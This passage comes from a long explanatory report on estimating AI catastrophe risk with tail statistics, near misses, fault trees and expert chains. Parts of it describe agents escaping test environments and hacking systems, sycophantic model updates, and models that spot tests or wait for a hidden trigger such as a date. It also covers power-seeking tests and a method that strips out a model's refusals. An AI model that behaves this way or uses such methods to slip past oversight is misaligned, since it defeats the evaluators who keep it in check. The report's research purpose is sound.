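The exceedance exponent was 0.74, so events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times rarer. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test. A lognormal and a power law with a cut-off fit slightly better, but the differences could be due to chance, and Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They then extended it far beyond the largest event in their data, the 2023 theft of files from users of the MOVEit transfer software. The losses below assume that an event the size of MOVEit costs $2 billion.

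| Size compared with MOVEit | Approximate loss | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | $2 billion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging, since two natural disasters in the past 20 years each cost more than $200 billion and insurers coped. But 206 years is the average return period over 10,000 fits to resampled data, and averaging return periods makes the risk look smaller than it is. An insurer who needs the yearly chance should average the yearly rates instead. For example, if half the fits gave 50 years and half gave 362, the average return period would be 206 years, but the average yearly chance would be 1.1%, or one event in 88 years.

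An exponent below 1 also means the average loss is infinite, as in Cirillo and Taleb's fit to epidemics. Dividing each loss in the table by its return period gives about $0.5 billion a year for events like MOVEit and $2.2 billion a year for events 1,000 times as large. The largest events, which we know least about, therefore account for most of the expected cost.

The historical record is another reason for caution. The fit implies about one event ten times the size of MOVEit in 28 years. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, the longer data set contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that victims are an imperfect guide to losses and that 82% of the recorded losses came in 1998–2004. That is a fair explanation, but it means the process changed, and we can't tell from five years of claims whether it will change again.

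The central assumption is that small incidents and catastrophes follow one distribution. The four catastrophes rank first, second, third and seventh by number of victims, which supports this assumption and the use of victims as a measure of size, but only up to losses of about $2 billion. The table extends to 100 and 1,000 times that size, a far bigger step than from modern geomagnetic storms to the Carrington event. People may also respond differently to a very large attack. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that were still unharmed switched off their computers to avoid infection. Such responses would make the real tail thinner than the fitted one.

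An extrapolation like this is valid if one mechanism produces events of all sizes, the events are independent, and the process stays the same from the first year of data to the last year of the forecast. Each condition is harder to meet for AI than for cyber insurance.

### Catastrophes with causes of their own

Chapman and colleagues suspect that the strongest magnetic storms are dragon-kings, a term Didier Sornette introduced in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines them as a separate population with its own mechanism. Nuclear accidents may be an example. Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest releases of radiation did not fit the pattern of the smaller ones, and *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential and Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that releases above some threshold turn into runaway disasters. A reactor's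 safety systems keep an accident small if they work, but once enough of them fail, nothing stops it from growing.

Evidence for dragon-kings is hard to get because they are rare. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) warns that the evidence is inconclusive in several of the proposed cases and that a dragon-king is difficult to tell apart from an ordinary large event. Sornette's candidates included "characteristic" earthquakes, and the characteristic earthquake model misled Japan's mapmakers before 2011. For AI, the idea is a reason to doubt an extrapolation, but it does not show that the true risk is higher.

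Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a mechanism that would make small incidents useless as evidence. Let α be some property of an AI system that varies, such as its autonomy or the computing power behind it, and let α_c be a critical value. The loss Y is

Y = 0 if α is below α_c

Y = g(x) if α is at or above α_c

Here x is the state that the system jumps to once it crosses the threshold α_c, and g converts that state into a loss. Below the threshold, the system always settles back into a safe state. At the threshold, that safe state disappears and the system moves to a distant one. An analyst who had watched the system for years below α_c would have recorded no losses and would know nothing about the size of the jump.

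This is a toy model without data, and its main theorem has a flaw. Perrier claims that the chance of a very large loss is practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. That is true only if the extra distance past the threshold, α_c, needed for a larger loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows. In Perrier's own working example, this distance grows instead. If g squares the state, doubling the loss requires going twice as far past the threshold. The size of the worst losses then depends on how far past the threshold systems are likely to go, which the model doesn't specify. The flaw doesn't affect the simpler point that a system with a threshold can look safe right up to it.

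Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) offers a compromise for cases where a similar older technology has a record. If AI-driven robots replace conventional ones in a warehouse, the analyst starts with the failure data for the old robots. Each failure then has a small chance ε of coming from a second, heavy-tailed distribution:

F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_ordinary(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

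F(t) is the chance that a failure is no larger than t. The method allows for a separate, extreme kind of disaster, but experts must initially estimate ε, the share of incidents of that kind. If the true share were 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,498 AI incidents would have an 86% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, finding none would only limit ε to about 1 in 500.

### One flaw in many places

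The standard calculation for independent failures does not apply when many companies use the same AI model. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies have one each year, and the number is rarely below 80 or above 120. If all the companies use one model and fail only because of a flaw in it, there is a 1% chance each year that all 10,000 fail, and otherwise none do. Both cases average 100 failures a year, but in the second case, a 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no failures.

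The real situation is somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. In 2025 an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions. Everyone who used that version received the update at roughly the same time, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, though none has yet caused a major loss.

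Each of the three companies offers several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and many developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. Both limit the damage, but insurers are less confident. They often exclude losses from a failure at the company that supplies the model, and they limit cover to tens of millions of dollars.

An analyst can partly account for shared causes by grouping related incidents, much as Roodman merged hours of magnetic disturbance into storms. Henderson and colleagues similarly combined more than 5,000 claims into about 150 events. For AI, the analyst would need to know which model and version was involved in each incident, but a news story about a chatbot's mistake may include only the name of the company that used it. Grouping past incidents also can't account for a shared failure that hasn't happened yet.

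### A record that goes out of date

Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without human help doubles about every four months. At that pace, a five-year record like the one in the cyber study would span 15 doublings, a factor of more than 30,000, so its first and last years would cover very different systems.

AI progress may be speeding up. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

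Statistical estimates are possible even when an industry keeps changing. Wheatley and colleagues point out that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that constantly learn and adapt, in reply to experts who say nuclear risk is unknowable because the industry redesigns its plants after every accident. They handled change by dividing accidents by the number of reactors in operation, letting the rate vary, and splitting the losses at 1980. But they had 59 accidents above $20 million in the 35 years after the split, with a stable distribution of losses, whereas AI has had no comparably stable period.

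Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to base prices partly on tests of the systems companies now use. They expect any insurer's private records of past losses to lose their value quickly.

### Near misses as evidence

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can provide data about a disaster before it happens. They also show which safeguards failed and which held.

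The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored near misses at power plants since it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Its analysts start with a computer model of the plant and mark the parts that failed in the event as broken. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

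Adding up the scores gives a rough accident rate. Suppose reactors had 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each scored at 1 in 1,000. The scores add up to 0.02 expected accidents, or one per 50,000 reactor-years, even though no core was damaged. The method's weak point is the plant model used to calculate the scores. Wheatley and colleagues cite several studies that compared such models with the historical record and found that the models greatly underestimate the risk. Specialists reply that most of the models cover only some causes of accidents, often leaving out external events such as floods. An incomplete model will give a precursor too low a score.

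*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points out that aviation has a mature confidential reporting scheme, while the equivalents for AI are less standardised. Even in aviation, some pilots stay silent because they fear blame. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI companies will voluntarily report near misses that could damage their reputation, and want governments to require some disclosure. California already requires the largest developers to report events such as a loss of control, and New York will from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note, however, that neither state requires the reports to be published.

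Some near misses have become public anyway. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, the European Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

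These cases show that an agent can leave a test environment. To estimate how often this happens, an analyst would need the number of comparable tests, including those in which the agent stayed inside. To treat the escapes as precursors, the analyst would need the probability that each could have led to something far worse, and no equivalent of the plant model exists to calculate it. If companies recorded ten escapes in a year, a probability of 1 in 100 for each would mean 0.1 expected catastrophes a year, while a probability of 1 in a million would mean 0.00001. Companies could narrow that range by publishing how many tests they ran, how far each agent got and what stopped it.

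## Measuring rare behaviour inside an AI model

Developers can send a model the same request thousands of times and count the bad answers, without waiting for it to fail in public. Seismologists can't rerun the 2011 Tohoku earthquake to see what else the fault might have done. Because the model is fixed and the number of queries is known, extreme value methods are better suited to rare model behaviour than to any other kind of AI failure.

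### A probability for every query

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. Most safety tests miss this because they record only one or a few answers per query. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A pass-or-fail test scores two refused queries the same, even if one has a p of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. But if many people send the first query, it will soon produce the unwanted behaviour.

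Elicitation probabilities put every query on a continuous scale, as Dst does for storms. If 1,000 queries produce no bad answers, an analyst who only counts failures can do little more than apply the rule of three, but one who knows p for each query can fit a tail to the largest of the 1,000 values.

A probability can't exceed 1, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore convert p into a score, using natural logarithms:

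ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but has no upper limit, much like the transformed death tolls that Cirillo and Taleb used to get around the ceiling of the world's population. Jones and colleagues then assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which is one of the shapes that extreme value theory allows. If a share 1/n of queries scores at least ψ, this means

log(1/n) = aψ + b

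They find a and b by fitting a straight line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line to a larger n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, which they convert back into a probability.

### Extending the line

In a test of 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores run from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. Suppose p is one in a million at the top 1% and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the line rises by about 0.41 each time queries become ten times rarer. Extending the line by two more tenfold steps gives a score of −1.41 at the top 0.001%, which corresponds to a p of about 1.7%.

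When p is written as a power of ten, adding a constant to the score multiplies the exponent by a constant. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each further step of the same size multiplies it by two-thirds.

| Share of queries | p as a power of ten | p |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 10^(−6) | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 10^(−4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 10^(−2.67) | 0.2% |
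| Top 0.001% | 10^(−1.78) | 1.7% |
| One in a billion | 10^(−0.35) | 45% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no bad answers. But a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that has about a 1.7% chance of producing a bad answer each time it is asked. A user who repeated that query 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

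The forecast depends heavily on the few highest scores. If p at the top 0.1% were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 3,000. In a test of this size, the top 0.1% is a single query. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still vary with which queries are in the test, and they give no uncertainty intervals. They fit the line by least squares to ranked data, which is close to the practice that Clauset and colleagues criticised for power laws, so it matters a lot whether the forecasts work in practice.

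The worst query isn't always the right thing to forecast. A developer may want to know how many queries have a p above some threshold, such as 50%, because those will produce the behaviour routinely. If one success would be a disaster, the developer needs the chance of at least one bad answer across the whole deployment:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one bad answer can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

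### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each substance, fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of them, and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a lognormal distribution, which describes all the queries rather than only the most dangerous ones.

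The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the lognormal forecasts. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error for a developer.

Jones and colleagues give the average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors. Where the errors depend on the size of the test, the table shows results for 1,000 queries. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned actions.

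| What they forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 6 times | 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 20 times | 320 times |
| Misaligned actions: worst case | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions: share of cases above 50% | 11 times | 13,000 times |

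An average error of 50 times seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method is usually a fair guide, but it sometimes fails badly, and the developer has no uncertainty interval that would show this risk.

To save computing time, Jones and colleagues based most of these results on the probability of only one exact sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers. A model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's p would exceed 50%. The keyword test is closer to what a developer wants to know, although a keyword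 doesn't guarantee usable instructions.

The experiment on misaligned actions is the closest to fears about loss of control. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that tell a model what role to play, and gave the model multiple-choice questions under each. One of the two answers had the model seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were good, but choosing an answer is very different from doing any of those things, and Jones and colleagues warn that a model might behave differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

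Jones and colleagues' forecasts covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test, because checking a longer forecast would have cost too much. A service's billion queries a day is a million times more than 1,000 test queries. They expect the line to hold at that scale. However, when they used it to decide which of two models should write test queries, it overestimated the risk by more as the forecasts got longer.

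### Estimating tiny probabilities cheaply

The smaller p is, the more answers a developer must sample to measure it directly. If p is one in 10,000, a decent estimate takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reduces this to about 500 with importance sampling, in which the analyst samples from a distribution where failures are more common and then corrects for the difference.

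1. Build an unsafe version of the model. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it. This weakens the refusals without any retraining.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, for instance by letting it write only the first few words of each answer before the original takes over.
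3. Generate k answers x from the unsafe version and have another language model judge which ones are harmful.
4. Weight each harmful answer by how likely the original is to write it, compared with the unsafe version, and average over all k answers.

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 100 out of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of those 100. The estimate is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

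On five small open models, these estimates mostly agreed with brute-force ones that used 10 to 20 times as many samples. But this check only works for probabilities that brute force can measure. One of the paper's estimates is five in a trillion, which is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. Most importance sampling estimates will also be too low if the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives.

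In the brute-force test, the researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. When they took only the single answer built from the most likely words, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, so the two models would have looked equally safe in an ordinary test. With 10,000 attempts per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

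Mistakes by the judge could inflate these numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer in 10,000 attempts, even if the model never misbehaved. The judge must do better than that on at least some models, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 18%. But measuring a p of one in a million requires a judge with an even lower false-alarm rate.

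The paper then tested how much the wording of a request affects p. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed p by several orders of magnitude. In one case, p for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, although the request still meant much the same thing. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone else words the request differently.

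The 7,725 rewrites also provided a test of forecasting. The researchers used 30% of them to predict the chance that the worst of n new queries would have a p above some threshold τ:

P(worst above τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a p of τ or less. The predictions closely matched the results on the other 70%. This is reassuring about the estimates of p, but the test is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The paper discusses extreme value theory, but this test uses the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to anything worse than the worst evaluation query. The second group was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split of the rewrites would put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

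Combining the two methods would be more useful. Jones and colleagues used fixed sentences because measuring p properly would have taken too much computation, and importance sampling requires much less. A developer could use it to estimate p for a few thousand queries and then extend a line through the highest scores. Only a developer or someone else with full access could do this, because building the unsafe version requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

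### Estimating a failure without finding one

Both methods start from particular queries. The non-profit Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of failure over a whole range of inputs without having to find one that makes the model fail. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that testers can't search thoroughly enough when failures are extremely rare, but that the model's internal calculations might still reveal how a failure could happen.

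Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires a model's output to meet three conditions at once. Each condition is met for one input in a million, so if they are independent, all three are met for one input in 10¹⁸. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but a few million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

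The estimate depends on the three events being independent. If the same unusual input sets off all three, the true chance is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. The challenge is to find such links by examining the model's internals.

In one approach, the analyst describes the range of possible inputs with a bell curve, works out roughly what the network's first layer does to it, and carries the result through each later layer to the output. The Center admits that this can go badly wrong because it keeps no record of how the network computed each number. For example, a network might compute the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and check that the two results match. They always do, but an analyst using this method would treat them as two separate coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

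Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first test of the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often language models with one to four layers would produce a particular next token (a word or part of a word), at true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One set of methods extrapolated from the model's internal activity, along the lines of the Center's proposal, which was meant to make searching for failing inputs unnecessary. The other used importance sampling, with a search for inputs that made the rare token more likely. Both did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best, at least on models where such inputs could be found.

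The Center has since had more success with a simpler problem. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Its method tracks averages, correlations and higher-order departures from a bell curve through each layer. Using as much computation as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,700.

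This is progress on rare events, but no one uses a network with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training creates particular patterns that the method doesn't track. The method's advantage over sampling also shrinks as networks get deeper. When estimating average outputs, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

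The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching the performance of sampling on one trained model with just 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion parameters. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) adds that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of the structure that training creates, and has spent very little time on realistic inputs. For now, a developer who wants to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs in a working language model has to use sampling in some form.

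### When users differ from the test

The assumption that real queries resemble test queries can fail when ordinary users phrase things differently, as the rewrites show. People who want a harmful answer will break it on purpose, because they can see which attempts fail and change them. The simulated attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments never adjusted their queries in response to the model's answers.

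A fitted tail describes how dangerous the rarest queries are, but forecasting failures from it requires assuming that those queries stay rare. In the worked example, the worst query in a billion had a p of 45%. If people kept writing queries at random, one like it would turn up about once in a billion queries. But if someone posts it online and 10,000 people copy it, the model will give about 4,500 bad answers.

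Jones and colleagues suggest measuring p on real queries after release and updating the forecast. Developers could treat a rising maximum as a warning before the first bad answer appears. This should work for gradual changes in what people ask, but if someone shares a query that causes a failure, developers may have no time to react. Developers can also search for queries that cause failures, but they may find ones that nobody would ever send, or look in the wrong place and miss the ones that people do send.

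### Models that recognise a test

More worryingly, the model may behave differently during a test. Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 1% of real opportunities, but recognises 999 out of 1,000 tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see the action once in 100,000 trials, and a forecast based on those trials would be 1,000 times too low.

The Alignment Research Center sees some hope in the remaining one in 100,000, because a model that is only pretending to be safe will occasionally mistake a test for real use, whereas a safe model should almost never carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. Even an inaccurate estimate is therefore useful if it shows that the chance of harmful behaviour is far higher than accidents would explain. The center also describes a model that doesn't need to recognise tests, because it misbehaves at random, too rarely for testers to notice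 but often enough to succeed eventually over a long deployment. Methods that estimate small probabilities with little computation are well suited to catching such a model.

They are much less useful if the model waits for a signal that testers can't reproduce. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who thought of this could put a false date in their queries. But the Center notes that a model could also wait for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. Every query in the test, and every query the line could reach, would then have a low p, because the dangerous queries belong to a different population. Dragon-kings pose the same problem, except that here the model could choose the threshold.

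### Long tasks and groups of systems

The experiments so far mostly involve one question and one answer, while agents carry out tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps. If each step had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake, a task of 1,000 steps would go wrong about 10% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes the model's later inputs, and the rewrites show that even small changes to the input can alter p enormously.

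Importance sampling can in principle cover a whole conversation. The analyst has to multiply the weights for the separate turns, so small mismatches between the safe and unsafe versions grow quickly. If each weight is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the product can be wrong by a factor of up to about 1,000 after ten turns. The analyst also needs a simulated user to write the other half of the conversation, and errors in that user's behaviour will carry through to the estimate.

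Some failures arise only when models interact. Two trading agents might each follow a sensible rule to sell when prices fall, and together cause a crash. Testing either agent alone would give a p of zero. The developer would have to test them together, and 100 different agents form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups.

### Behaviours nobody defined

Before measuring p, someone has to decide what counts as the behaviour. Elicitation probabilities cover only the behaviours on the developer's list, whereas the argument from humanity's long survival also covers unknown dangers. A model can have a tiny p for every listed behaviour and still do something harmful that isn't on the list.

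A broader definition, such as "any action that causes large-scale harm", would cover more, but the judge would then have to recognise harm of a kind it may never have seen. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model as the judge and letting it take extra time, question the stronger model and run its own experiments, but says it doesn't yet know how to build a reliable judge. If the weaker model has even a small chance of spotting each harmful action, the estimate may still show that the stronger model is dangerous. But if the stronger model can find harmful actions that the judge can never recognise, it can take them while the estimated risk stays close to zero.

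## Building an estimate from parts and from expert judgement

Even if a catastrophe has never happened, some of the steps that would lead to it may have. Pumps and generators break often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failures that would have to combine to cause it. The pandemic simulations work in much the same way. Nobody has measured the probabilities of most of the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, so experts have to judge them.

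### Fault trees and event trees

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI review, describes the two standard tools, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes, which are joined by AND gates, where all of them must occur, or OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree starts from a first failure and works forwards, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds. Analysts often use a fault tree to estimate the chance that a safeguard in the event tree fails.

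Suppose a reactor needs electricity to cool its core and loses its outside supply once in ten years on average. It has two backup generators. A generator fails if it doesn't start (0.7%) or if its fuel line blocks (0.3%). This is an OR gate, and for chances this small we can add them to get 1%. The reactor then loses all power only if both generators fail, which is an AND gate. If the two failures are independent, we multiply 1% by 1% and get 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the crew fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten.

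| Step | Chance | Average frequency of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power fails | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| Both generators fail | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 100,000 years |
| The crew is too late | 1 in 10 | Once in 1 million years |

Now suppose one power loss in 1,000 comes from a flood that also disables both generators and keeps the crew away. Each generator still fails about 1% of the time and the crew about 10% of the time, so an engineer who checked each number separately would find nothing wrong. But floods alone damage the core once in 10,000 years, which is 100 times the rate calculated from the tree.

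A fault tree can include the flood if the analyst thinks of it. The flood would appear as a single event sufficient to cause the accident, which is the kind of cause analysts look for first. For looser connections, Touzet and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the chance of each event depends on the events that feed into it. The analyst could enter one failure rate for dry days and another for floods, but would still have to know that the connection exists.

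### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

The world's reactors have now run for long enough to test such predictions. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) tests the most cautious prediction for light water reactors, the most common type, which is one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. By then, the world's reactors had run for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, so the prediction implied about one case. There had been three to five, depending on whether the three cores damaged at Fukushima count as one event or three.

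The three Fukushima meltdowns should count as one event in a Poisson test, because the same tsunami caused them all. Over 15,000 reactor-years, the predicted rate gives a 19% chance of three or more events, so the record doesn't refute it. An average rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year across the whole fleet would give only about a 1 in 2,000 chance. The result also depends on what counts as an accident. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, lists two major accidents in more than 18,500 reactor-years, which is close to the cautious prediction. Broader counts of core damage reach eight in about 15,000 reactor-years, five times the prediction.

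Fukushima shows how an estimate built from parts can omit the hazard that causes the accident. According to the US National Academies, Japanese operators' risk assessments covered only failures that began inside the plant, which excluded tsunamis. The assessments also treated each reactor separately, except for shared systems, so they could not give the chance of an accident at three reactors at once.

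Estimates for the Space Shuttle were even further apart. A press report quoted on the website collectSPACE compares what NASA's staff believed when the Shuttle began flying with what a later NASA study found. The table's last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight | Chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the time | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
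| Engineers at the time | About 1 in 100 | 22% |
| NASA's later study | 1 in 9 for nine flights, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

*Challenger* broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight, in January 1986. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

The later figures are also calculations. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that NASA used its final risk model and the lessons of 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. One loss in 25 flights fits those figures reasonably well, but it would also fit a rate several times lower. If the later study is right, even the engineers were about ten times too optimistic, probably because some dangers could only be discovered by flying. Forecasters of AI catastrophe cannot rely on correcting their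 estimates this way, because the first failure might leave no opportunity to learn from it.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of this kind for AI. The estimate concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve. Each probability in the chain is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

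| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
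| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022. Using low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed important that day.

The main advantage of the chain is that people who disagree can identify the step they disagree on. A reader who thinks AI progress since 2021 has made the first step certain can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the final estimate to 7.9%. The fifth step is harder to revise. Carlsmith gave it 40% because $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world might still respond in time.

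Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the total too low. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so the total tends to fall with every step they add. If they give each step 80%, the total is 26% for six steps and 11% for ten. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does today.

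The chain also leaves out routes that skip a step. For example, researchers might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these routes. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps and again got about 5%. This is weak support, because Carlsmith was trying to make the versions agree.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to suspect the total is too high. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it.

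### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Several other researchers estimated the same six probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, reports that their overall estimates varied enormously, with a median of 9.15%.

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps but set no deadline and assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates instead treated each step as a range of possible values and arrived at 1.6%, concluding that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

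*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that when we multiply the probabilities of several steps, uncertainty about each step lowers the median of the product but does not change the mean. Suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, and we think each has either a 10% or a 90% chance, with both values equally plausible. The four combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if we had given each step 50%. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, so the lower median does not indicate a lower risk.

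The mean stays the same only if our uncertainties about the steps are unrelated:

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

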